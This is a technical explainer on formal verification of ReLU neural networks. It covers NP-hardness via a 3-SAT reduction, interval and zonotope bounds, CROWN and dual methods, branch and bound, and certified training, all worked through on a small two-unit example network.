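A linear function on a triangle is largest at a corner, so checking the corners gives the maximum for each row. With more input variables, the pieces have more sides and too many corners to list. Finding the maximum on one piece is then a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently.

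There are too many pieces to check one by one, because n ReLUs have 2^n on/off patterns. Twenty ReLUs need about a million linear programs, and forty need about a trillion. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it has 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

Many of these patterns cannot occur. In a first layer with two inputs, each ReLU switches on or off across a straight line, and n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. Ten ReLUs therefore produce at most 56 of their 1,024 patterns. In the network with the spike, only 13 of the 32 patterns occur in the square, partly because the three ReLUs that form the spike switch on in a fixed order as x1 rises, so the third is never on while the first is off.

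The saving is largest when there are few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. If the ReLUs form six layers of 50, each layer can cut any existing piece into at most about 2.4 million smaller ones. The total is then at most 2.4 million to the sixth power, or about 2 × 10^38, which is far below 10^90 but still too many to enumerate. With 784 inputs, a first layer of 500 ReLUs can produce all 2^500 patterns, so there may be no saving.

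A small input region can also rule out patterns. If x1 is between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 is between 0 and 0.2, both ReLUs of the small network are always on, and the maximum output is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. But all four patterns meet at the origin, so every region around it, however small, contains all four.

### A logical formula written as a network

Katz and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that any method, even one that avoids going through the patterns, is fast for every network. They showed that a verifier could be used to solve logic puzzles of a kind known to be hard.

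The puzzle is 3-SAT. It consists of variables that are true or false and a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. An example with two clauses is

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

To turn this into a network, write 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of a is 1 − a. The first clause becomes

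1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Replacing a and b by their negations turns the second clause into 1 − ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

However, a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. If every variable is 0.5, so is every negation. The three terms in any clause then add up to 1.5, and the clause counts as true. Without a further condition, every formula would appear to have a solution. The network therefore subtracts a penalty for each variable,

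g(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1).

The penalty equals x for x from 0 to 0.5 and 1 − x for x from 0.5 to 1, so between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the endpoints. The output y is the sum of the two clause terms minus the three penalties.

| a | b | c | Clause terms | Penalties | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 |

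No clause term can exceed 1 and no penalty can be negative, so y reaches 2 only when both clauses are true and every variable is 0 or 1. A verifier checking whether y stays below 2 for all inputs between 0 and 1 returns "violated" with the counterexample (1, 0, 0), which solves the puzzle. Each clause excludes one of the eight possible assignments, so adding the other six clauses on these variables would leave no solution. A complete verifier checking whether y stays below 8 would then return "holds".

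The same method turns any 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and at most m + 2n ReLUs. The translation is quick, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also be used to solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

### Repairs to the proof

The clause and negation terms come from Katz and colleagues, and the penalty g comes from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Katz and colleagues had tried to keep each variable close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε for a very small ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that this condition allows every value between 0 and 1, and they supplied a working replacement. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, both ReLUs return zero and the original condition holds.

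Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that the problem is in NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as evidence, since anyone can run the network on it, but they did not show that a counterexample with a manageable number of digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU, and a linear program then finds a suitable input. Their argument also implies that a short counterexample always exists, so the counterexample can serve as evidence too.

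Finding a counterexample is therefore NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A counterexample is short evidence that a property is violated, but nobody knows a general form of short evidence that a property holds, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

### What the worst case implies

Unless P = NP, which few researchers expect, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network and specification, whether a counterexample exists. According to Sälzer and Lange, the problem remains NP-complete even with one hidden layer and a single output, and also when the weights and constants take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero. If the number of ReLUs, n, has a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, but the constant factor then includes solving the 2^n linear programs.

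In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) ask whether a small number of inputs makes the problem easy. For a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n ReLUs, the number of linear pieces grows no faster than n^(k·d). Checking them all takes polynomial time for fixed d and k, but the exponent rises with d and k. They show that no method can do essentially better in general, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

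None of this shows that a particular trained network is hard to verify. The networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and a network trained to recognise digits may have a structure that makes it much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues' verifier, which splits into cases only when necessary, proved that 42 of the ACAS Xu networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. This took about eight hours and 52,080 splits in total, although each network has up to 10^90 patterns. On another property, the verifier ran out of time on a single network of the same size. So the theorem and the number of ReLUs are both poor guides to how long a given proof will take.

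Puzzle networks are useful for testing verifiers, because an ordinary 3-SAT solver can supply the correct answer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* includes 96 of them, and the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe also has a set of them.

### Approximate answers can be hard too

A user may not need to know the exact size, r0, of the smallest input change that makes the model fail. It would often be enough for a verifier to prove that no change smaller than r causes a failure, with r guaranteed to be at least half of r0. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang et al., 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can provide even this guarantee for every network. If the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs, no such algorithm can keep the ratio r0/r below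 about ln n for every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is 9.2.

The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element. For example, suppose the elements are 1 to 4 and the sets are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {2, 3}. The network has one on/off input per set and one unit per element. Each unit applies the same "or" formula as a clause to the inputs for the sets that contain its element. The output turns positive only when all four units are 1. If every input starts at 0, the smallest harmful change switches on the inputs for {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so its size is 2, the same as the smallest cover. Approximating the smallest cover to within a factor of about ln n is known to be NP-hard, so approximating the smallest harmful change that closely is too.

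For inputs that can take any value between 0 and 1, Weng and colleagues add units for the sets and for finding maxima and minima, but their n still seems to count only the elements. The exact constant in front of ln n is doubtful as a result, though the logarithmic growth still holds. The theorem also does not cover the usual limit on the change to each pixel, because it measures the total change.

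Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. Computing the Lipschitz constant that the grid method needs is also NP-hard, and with two or more hidden layers, even approximating it is NP-hard. Multiplying together a measure of the size of each layer's weights gives a quick upper limit on the constant, but Weng and colleagues found that the safe distance this limit guarantees is often close to zero for deep networks.

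These theorems rule out a fast method with a guaranteed ratio on every network, but they still allow one whose bounds are always valid and often close. In the same paper, Weng and colleagues present two such methods, which bound the outputs for all the inputs in a region at once. On small networks, these methods certified distances within a factor of two to three of the exact ones and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Katz and colleagues' verifier.

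## How can geometric bounds prove something about every input at once?

Geometric bounds replace the set of outputs a network can produce, which may have a complicated shape, with a larger, simpler shape that contains it. If every point in the larger shape meets the specification, so does every output, and the verifier has proved the specification for the whole input region. For the small network with two ReLU units, the true maximum of y is 2, while the simplest shape gives an upper bound of 4 and a better one gives 3.

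### Why an enclosure can prove a property but not refute it

Let R be the set of outputs the network can produce from the input region, S the enclosing shape, and A the set of acceptable outputs. If R lies inside S and S lies inside A, then R lies inside A. The verifier can therefore show that every output from the region is acceptable without computing R.

To build S, the verifier needs a rule for each type of layer. Given a shape that contains every possible input to the layer, the rule must produce a shape that contains every possible output. The verifier starts with the input region and applies these rules one layer at a time to reach S. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to neural networks, adapting it from abstract interpretation, a long-established framework for analysing ordinary programs.

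If S extends beyond A, the verifier cannot determine whether the property holds, because the part of S outside A may contain real outputs or only points that the enclosure added. For example, an upper bound of 4 on the small network's output exceeds both the limit of 1.5, which the network breaks, and the limit of 2.5, which it keeps. The verifier must return "unknown" in both cases, so the method is sound but incomplete.

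A one-sided answer can still help detect attacks. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, propose checking the neighbourhood of each image a classifier receives. If the bounds prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the neighbourhood, nobody can have changed that answer by altering a nearby image. Otherwise the system flags the image. This will flag some harmless images, but it will not miss an adversarial example within the chosen distance.

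### Boxes

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each number in the network its own interval. Interval bound propagation calculates these intervals layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

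μ′ = W · μ + b
r′ = |W| · r,

where |W| is the table of weights without their minus signs. The minus signs don't matter for the radius because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction raises the sum. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the verifier only has to apply it to the two ends of the interval.

On the small network, the calculation goes as follows:

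1. Each input lies in [−1, 1], so its centre is 0 and its radius is 1.
2. Each sum, x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies in [−2, 2].
3. Each ReLU output lies in [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1.
4. The output y has centre 2 and radius 2, so it lies in [0, 4].

The limits of 2.5 and 3.5 both hold for this network, but the box proves neither. Each interval in steps 2 and 3 is exact, and the error comes from adding them. For y to reach 4, both h1 and h2 would have to be 2, but h1 is 2 only at (1, 1), where h2 is 0. The box doesn't capture this connection because it treats h1 and h2 as if they had separate inputs.

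This error does not depend on the ReLUs. If x1 is between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 is between 0 and 0.2, both units are always on and y is 2 · x1, which lies in [1.2, 1.6]. The two sums have centres 0.8 and 0.6, and both have radius 0.2, so the box for y is [1, 1.8]. This is twice as wide as the true range, but it is enough to prove the limit of 2.5 for that region.

Even a loose box cannot miss a failure. The version of the network with the added spike exceeds 2.5 only in a narrow strip, which a search with the wrong step size skips. Interval bound propagation gives that network an upper bound of 8, which is too high to prove anything useful but holds for every input in the strip. It would still hold if the spike were a thousand times narrower.

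Gowal and colleagues estimate that calculating the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the centres and one for the radii. They also describe a way to avoid some of the error without extra computation. Suppose a classifier's score for class A is h1 + 1 and its score for class B is h1, where h1 lies in [0, 2]. Class A always wins by 1. But A's interval is [1, 3] and B's is [0, 2], so the intervals overlap and don't prove that A always wins. If the verifier subtracts one score from the other before it calculates the interval, h1 cancels and the margin is exactly 1. This works only for the last layer, and the intervals for earlier layers remain loose. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks, and they use them mainly to train networks for which the bounds are tight.

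### The triangle relaxation

A tighter enclosure has to preserve some of the connection between a ReLU's output and the network's inputs. Write z for the sum that enters a ReLU and h for the number that comes out. Suppose the verifier knows that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces the ReLU with three inequalities:

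h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises. The line in the third inequality joins the two ends of this graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Since the graph bends only upwards, it never rises above the line. The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex shape that contains the whole graph. If l and u are both positive or both negative, no relaxation is necessary, because h always equals z or is always zero. Researchers call such a unit stable.

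On the small network, l is −2 and u is 2 for both units, so

h ≤ 2(z + 2)/4 = 0.5z + 1.

Adding the inequalities for h1 and h2 gives

y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2.

Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This proves that y never exceeds 3.5, but not that it never exceeds 2.5. The bound is tighter than the one from the box because x2 cancels. The verifier adds the upper bounds on h1 and h2 while they are still written in terms of the inputs, and x2 raises one bound by the same amount that it lowers the other.

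On a graph with h1 and h2 as axes, the box is a square with one corner at (2, 2). The values the network can produce fill only the half of the square where h1 + h2 is at most 2. The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 3 cuts off the corner at (2, 2) but leaves a strip of impossible values. Kohli and colleagues describe DeepMind's method as adding "cutting planes" that refine the boxes from interval bound propagation.

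The remaining error comes from the gap between the ReLU and the line above it. At (1, 0), both sums are 1 and both ReLUs return 1, but the triangle allows each to return 1.5. The gap is widest at z = 0, where it is −ul/(u − l), or 1 on this network. If l were −0.1 instead of −2, the widest gap would be less than 0.1. The quality of the bound therefore depends heavily on how tightly the verifier bounds each sum. Ehlers starts with ranges from interval arithmetic and narrows them by solving linear programs for the smallest and largest value at each unit. Narrower ranges give smaller triangles, and he can repeat the process.

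These linear programs take a lot of computation because they have a variable for every unit in the network. Wong and Kolter say that solving one with standard methods for every image and every wrong class is intractable. Several other methods need less computation because they keep only part of the information in the triangles.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a shape that can record when two numbers depend on the same input. It describes every number in a layer as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, called noise symbols, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. On the small network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, where e1 and e2 are noise symbols. The two sums are then

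z1 = e1 + e2
z2 = e1 − e2.

Both formulas are exact, and they show that the sums share their inputs. Weighted sums add no error to a zonotope, so all the error comes from the nonlinear functions.

For a ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative, the verifier replaces the triangle with a band between two parallel lines. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, give the standard formula,

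h = λz + μ + μ · e(new), with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Here μ is half the height of the band, and e(new) is a new noise symbol that can place h anywhere inside it. On the small network, λ and μ are both 0.5, so

h1 = 0.5(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5 · e3
h2 = 0.5(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5 · e4
y = 1 + e1 + 0.5 · e3 + 0.5 · e4.

The symbol e2 cancels, as x2 did before. Setting the remaining symbols to 1 or −1 gives a range of [−1, 3] for y. The upper bound is the same as the triangle's because the upper edge of the band is the top of the triangle. The lower bound is worse than the box's lower bound of 0 because the lower edge of the band is a line with the same slope as the upper edge, and it falls below zero when z is negative. The box's range and this one are both valid, so a verifier can calculate both and conclude that y lies in [0, 3].

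Passing a zonotope through a layer takes about as much computation as passing one ordinary image through it for every noise symbol, while a box takes about as much as two images. The zonotope for a digit image with 784 pixels starts with 784 noise symbols, and each unstable unit adds another.

The running example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) is a network with the same weights and inputs between 0 and 1. The paper obtains the range [0, 3], which is no tighter than the range from a box, apparently because its error term is twice as large as necessary. The standard formula gives [0, 2.5], and the true range is [0, 2]. The paper's range is still valid, because too large an error term makes a bound looser but not false.

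A verifier can recover the triangle by adding the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z to the zonotope. Debbas and colleagues call the result a constrained zonotope. On the small network it would give [0, 3] directly, but calculating its range requires linear programming again.

### Curves and rounding

Many networks contain smooth nonlinear functions, such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Zonotope methods treat these functions much like a ReLU. They choose a straight line close to the curve, calculate how far the curve can lie above or below it, and cover the difference with a new noise symbol. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) handled tanh and the similar sigmoid function this way, and the approach has changed little since. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a verifier called CORA encloses the nonlinear layers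 of language models with a linear approximation and an interval for its error.

*From Points to Sets* (2026) uses the slope of the line between the curve's two ends,

m = (tanh(u) − tanh(l))/(u − l).

Suppose that the small network used tanh instead of ReLU. Each sum still lies in [−2, 2], so m is 0.482, and tanh(z) never differs from 0.482z by more than 0.283. The zonotope for the output is then

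y = 0.964 · e1 + 0.283 · e3 + 0.283 · e4,

which is at most 1.529. The true maximum is 1.523, at (1, 0), and the box gives 1.928. The bound is this good partly by luck, because the curve is furthest above the line at z = 0.91, very close to the sums at (1, 0).

Debbas and colleagues extend zonotopes to quantised networks, which store numbers as small integers to save memory and time. After each sum, such a network rounds the result to the nearest integer and then clamps it, replacing any value below zero or above a fixed maximum with the nearest allowed value. Treating the two operations separately requires two new noise symbols per unit. They instead fit a single band to the staircase-shaped function that the two operations form together, which requires only one. For a sum that lies between −2 and 2 and cannot reach the upper limit, their formula gives an error of 0.71 in each direction,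 compared with 0.88 when rounding and clamping are treated separately.

Debbas and colleagues used these zonotopes to bound how much the quantised output can differ from the original. They tested them on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks against an existing method that also keeps linear relationships between numbers. Plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times faster on average. Constrained zonotopes gave bounds 70 to 85% narrower in 65 to 80% less time on the two smallest input regions, but the older method gave tighter bounds on larger regions. Adding more conditions per unit to follow the staircase more closely narrowed the bounds by less than 0.6%. The simpler version was 35 to 46% faster, so they use it as their main method.

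Networks on analog chips pose a different problem, because manufacturing differences affect the chip's calculations. If both a weight and the number it multiplies can vary, their product contains terms such as e1 · e2. An ordinary zonotope cannot express such a term and has to cover it with a new symbol that has no connection to e1 and e2. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) uses a more general shape that can keep products of symbols.

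### Working backwards from the output

A zonotope carries information about every unit forwards through the network, whether or not the specification depends on it. Another family of methods starts with the quantity in the specification and works backwards. Weng and colleagues' Fast-Lin, one of the two quick methods from their 2018 paper, does this for ReLU networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, generalise it to other functions in a method called CROWN. To find an upper bound, CROWN proceeds as follows:

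1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU output with a line above it if its weight is positive, and with a line below it if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each z with its formula in terms of the layer before.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, then give each input its worst allowed value.

A lower bound uses the line below the ReLU wherever the upper bound used the line above it, and vice versa. The line above the ReLU is the top of the triangle, so on the small network CROWN again finds that y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3. The line below the ReLU can be h ≥ a · z for any a between 0 and 1, because a · z is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative. The choice of a greatly affects the lower bound.

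| a | Lower bound on y in terms of x1 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | x1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 · x1 | −2 |

Fast-Lin sets a to u/(u − l), which is 0.5 here, so its two lines are parallel and it finds the same range as the zonotope. CROWN sets a = 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and a = 0 otherwise, to minimise the area between the line and the ReLU. On the small network both values give the same area, so CROWN sets a = 1 and gets the worst lower bound in the table. Minimising the area at each unit therefore doesn't guarantee a good bound on the output. But every value of a is valid, so the verifier can try several and keep the best bound.

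*Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) states that Fast-Lin's bounds are tighter than those from interval bound propagation. On the small network, Fast-Lin's upper bound is tighter (3 instead of 4), but its lower bound is looser (−1 instead of 0). The paper also makes the weaker claim that linear methods "typically" find tighter bounds.

On larger ReLU networks, CROWN's rule for choosing a did help. Zhang and colleagues measured the largest change to an image that each method could prove harmless, averaged over 100 images. CROWN's figures were 19 to 26% higher than Fast-Lin's and took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long to calculate. For a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 units, CROWN could prove a change of 0.00997 per pixel harmless. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven such layers, the figure was only 0.00169, which is less than half a brightness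 step on the usual pixel scale. So in the CIFAR-10 case, the average region covered by the proof contained no ordinary image file except the original. (This reflects both the network and the method, since a network with adversarial examples nearby has no larger safe region to find.)

Working backwards takes a lot of computation, mainly because each line depends on l and u. The verifier first has to find the range of every sum in the network, and each range needs its own backward calculation. For m layers of n units, the total work grows as m²n³, while an ordinary run of the network grows as mn². Verification therefore takes about mn times as much work as an ordinary run, or roughly 4,000 times as much for the digit classifier. CROWN still took only 3.6 seconds per digit image on one processor core. Weng and colleagues report that their methods are at least 100 times faster than those that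 solve linear programs, with bounds of similar quality.

To gain this speed, the verifier keeps only one of the triangle's two lower sides at each unit, whereas a linear program keeps both. The verifier has to choose that side before it can compute which would give the best bound on the output.

### Any multiplier gives a valid bound

The methods so far build an enclosure and then look for its worst point. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) instead treat verification as an optimisation problem, looking for the largest violation of the specification subject to the condition that every number in the network follows from the numbers before it. Since this problem is NP-hard, they replace the condition with a penalty for violating it.

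For the small network, the problem is to maximise ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) under the conditions z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Choose a number p, called a multiplier, and maximise

ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − p · (z1 − x1 − x2) − p · (z2 − x1 + x2)

instead, letting z1 and z2 take any values in [−2, 2] and x1 and x2 any values in [−1, 1]. In a real run of the network, both brackets are zero and the expression equals y. Every real run is still among the allowed combinations, so the maximum of the new expression cannot be lower than the true maximum of y. This argument works for any p, so any choice of p gives a valid upper bound.

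The new problem is much easier, because the expression splits into separate parts:

(ReLU(z1) − p · z1) + (ReLU(z2) − p · z2) + 2p · x1.

Each ReLU part is piecewise linear, so it reaches its maximum at z = −2, 0 or 2. For p between 0 and 1, this maximum is the larger of 2p and 2 − 2p, and the maximum of the input part is 2p.

| p | Largest value of each ReLU part | Largest value of the input part | Bound on y |
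|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3/4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

With p = 0, there is no penalty for breaking the condition, and the bound is the same as the box's. The best choice is p = 1/2, which gives the triangle's bound of 3. A poor choice such as p = 1 gives a valid but useless bound. The verifier doesn't need the best p to prove the limit of 3.5, since p = 1/4 is enough.

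A real network has a separate multiplier for each such condition, and the verifier improves them step by step. Dvijotham and colleagues call the method "anytime" because the verifier can stop at any step with a valid bound. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) notes that any multipliers that bring the bound down to the limit are sufficient, so a trained model can suggest them. Bad suggestions may leave a true property unproved, but the bound is still valid, so they cannot make the verifier unsound.

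Wong and Kolter avoid the search. They show that the dual of the triangle relaxation, the problem of finding the best multipliers, has the form of a network very similar to the one that computes gradients in training. They fix the remaining free values at u/(u − l), the slope that Fast-Lin uses, and obtain a bound from a single backward pass. On the small network, this again gives [−1, 3]. Searching over those values could raise the lower bound to 0 but would take more time.

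The dual method is more general than the triangle because it requires only that the verifier can maximise each part on its own. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it on networks with tanh and sigmoid units, allowing 300 seconds for each combination of image and wrong class. For changes of up to about two brightness steps per pixel, the proved upper bounds on the error rate were close to the error rates an attack achieved. They also bounded more complicated quantities, such as how far the sum of two predicted digits could be from the true sum when an attacker could divide a fixed amount of change between the two images.

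Searching for bad inputs gives lower bounds on the true maximum, and searching for multipliers gives upper bounds. For the small network, the input (1, 0) shows that the maximum is at least 2, and the multiplier 1/2 shows that it is at most 3. The limit of 2.5 lies between these bounds. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that their method is equivalent to Ehlers' linear program for ReLU networks, so no choice of multipliers can bring the bound below 3 as long as the verifier knows only that each sum lies in [−2, 2].

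## What if the bounds are too loose, and how large a model can be verified?

When a verifier's bounds are too loose to settle a question, it can divide the problem into cases and bound each one separately, which is called branch and bound. It can also add conditions that link several units, and developers can train a network so that simple bounds fit it closely. With these methods, the best verifier of 2026 settled over 90% of the questions in the field's annual competition. Most of those questions concern small networks, and proofs about language models still cover only parts of models such as GPT-2, for very small changes to the input.

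### Splitting a problem into cases

For the small network with two ReLU units, the triangle relaxation proves that y never exceeds 3, which leaves the limit of 2.5 open. The bound is loose because the verifier does not know whether each unit is on or off, so it splits the problem on that question:

1. If x1 + x2 is negative, h1 is 0 and y = h2. Since h2 lies in [0, 2], y is at most 2.
2. If x1 + x2 is zero or positive, h1 equals x1 + x2. The verifier still has to use the line above h2, which gives y ≤ (x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1. This reaches 3 at (1, 1), so the verifier splits this case on the sign of x1 − x2.
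3. If x1 − x2 is negative, h2 is 0 and y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
4. If x1 − x2 is zero or positive, y = 2 · x1, which is at most 2.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 cover the whole square, so y never exceeds 2.5. The network has four on/off patterns, but the proof needs only three cases because the first case required no second split. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a case that the verifier settles after ten splits covers 2^290 patterns.

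The limit of 1.5, however, does not hold. The first case has a bound of 2, and running the network at (1, −1) gives y = 2, which is a counterexample. Many verifiers run an attack such as PGD before they split anything, since finding a counterexample ends the search immediately.

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because, in the worst case, the verifier splits on every ReLU and solves a linear program for each on/off pattern, though it tends to finish long before that.

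Every split adds a condition that the bounds should take into account. In step 4 both sums are at least zero, so x1 is at least zero and y cannot be negative. A backward calculation that ignores this takes the lowest value of 2 · x1 on the whole square, which is −2. A method called β-CROWN includes the conditions with multipliers. For any β of zero or more,

y ≥ 2 · x1 − β · (x1 + x2) − β · (x1 − x2) = 2(1 − β) · x1,

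because it only subtracts quantities that are zero or positive in this case. Setting β = 1 gives the correct lower bound of 0, at far less cost than a linear program.

A verifier can also split the input region, here at x1 = 0.5. The triangle's bound on the small network is y ≤ x1 + 2, which proves the limit of 2.5 wherever x1 is at most 0.5. For x1 between 0.5 and 1, each sum lies in [−0.5, 2], so the triangles are smaller and give y ≤ 1.6 · x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4 and completes the proof. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar step in the verifier α,β-CROWN, which removes parts of the region it has already settled and tightens the bounds on the rest. Its developers report that this more than halved the running time on one set of control problems.

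Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of every number in a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2^3072 boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones.

### Linking several units

Better lines around each ReLU can't replace splitting. Even the triangle, the tightest convex shape for a single ReLU, allows both units to return 1.5 at (1, 0), so no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can prove a bound below 3 without narrower ranges for the sums. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

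Some of the looseness in fast methods is not caused by this barrier, and optimisation can remove it. CROWN sets the slope of the line below each ReLU by a simple rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the output bounds and the ranges of the sums in earlier layers. On the small network this raises the lower bound from −2 to 0, but the upper bound stays at 3 because the slope of the upper line can't be adjusted and the ranges are already exact.

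To get past the barrier, the verifier has to consider several units together. Methods that use multipliers, like the one from Dvijotham and colleagues, treat each unit independently. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) builds on these methods, using zonotopes to track how the units are related. On the small network, the two sums can't both be 2, since |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| never exceeds 2. The largest value of ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) under that condition is 2, the true maximum. For a wide layer, however, finding this maximum amounts to verifying a network with one hidden layer, which is itself NP-complete.

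A cutting plane is an inequality that every relevant run of the network satisfies but some of the false combinations do not. Let d1 be 1 if the first unit is on and 0 if it is off, and define d2 in the same way for the second. Neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 2, and each is 0 when its unit is off, so

h1 ≤ 2 · d1 and h2 ≤ 2 · d2.

A relaxation lets d1 and d2 take any value between 0 and 1, and the false combination of h1 = h2 = 1.5 needs both to be at least 0.75. Now suppose the verifier has already settled the case in which both units are on, where y = 2 · x1. In every remaining case at least one unit is off, so it can add the cut d1 + d2 ≤ 1. It follows that

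y = h1 + h2 ≤ 2(d1 + d2) ≤ 2,

and one case plus one inequality finishes the proof. The α,β-CROWN verifier includes a method, BICCOS, that infers cuts from branch and bound. In a large network, a single cut may rule out combinations in thousands of unfinished cases.

### Training a network to suit the bounds

Developers who can retrain the network have another option, which is to make it easy to verify. Gowal and colleagues did this in 2018 by adding interval bounds to the training loss:

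total loss = κ · loss(ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores).

The worst-case scores combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for the others. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a sloth a score of 3 for sloth and 2 for race car, and the intervals over the region are [2, 4] and [1, 3]. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.31. The worst-case scores are 2 for sloth and 3 for race car, which give a loss of 1.31. At κ = 0.5, the total is 0.81. Training reduces this total by separating the two intervals. Once the lower bound for sloth exceeds the upper bound for race car, the classification is certified for the whole region.

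Interval bounds are the loosest available, but training with them can produce a better network than training with tighter bounds. One reason is that they change smoothly when the weights change. On the small network, CROWN gives a lower bound of −2. If a slight change to the constants shifted the range of each sum from [−2, 2] to [−2.01, 1.99], CROWN's rule would choose a different slope and the bound would jump to 0. Gradient descent cannot follow such a jump, while the interval bound is 0 in both cases. Interval bounds also take so little computation that developers can compute them at every training step.

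Another reason is that the looseness of a bound depends on how the network computes its answer. A network that computed 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2 · x1 and output the largest would give the same outputs as the small network, but its interval bound would be exactly 2 instead of 4. Training with interval bounds favors networks of this kind. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theoretical results that networks suited to interval analysis exist in general, but notes that the known construction is likely exponential in the size of the input domain. Training has to find a usable network without that construction, and the resulting networks are less accurate.

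Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition organisers, trained with a recent method that uses interval bounds. For each network, he ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional network with seven layers, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and limit per pixel | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
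|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
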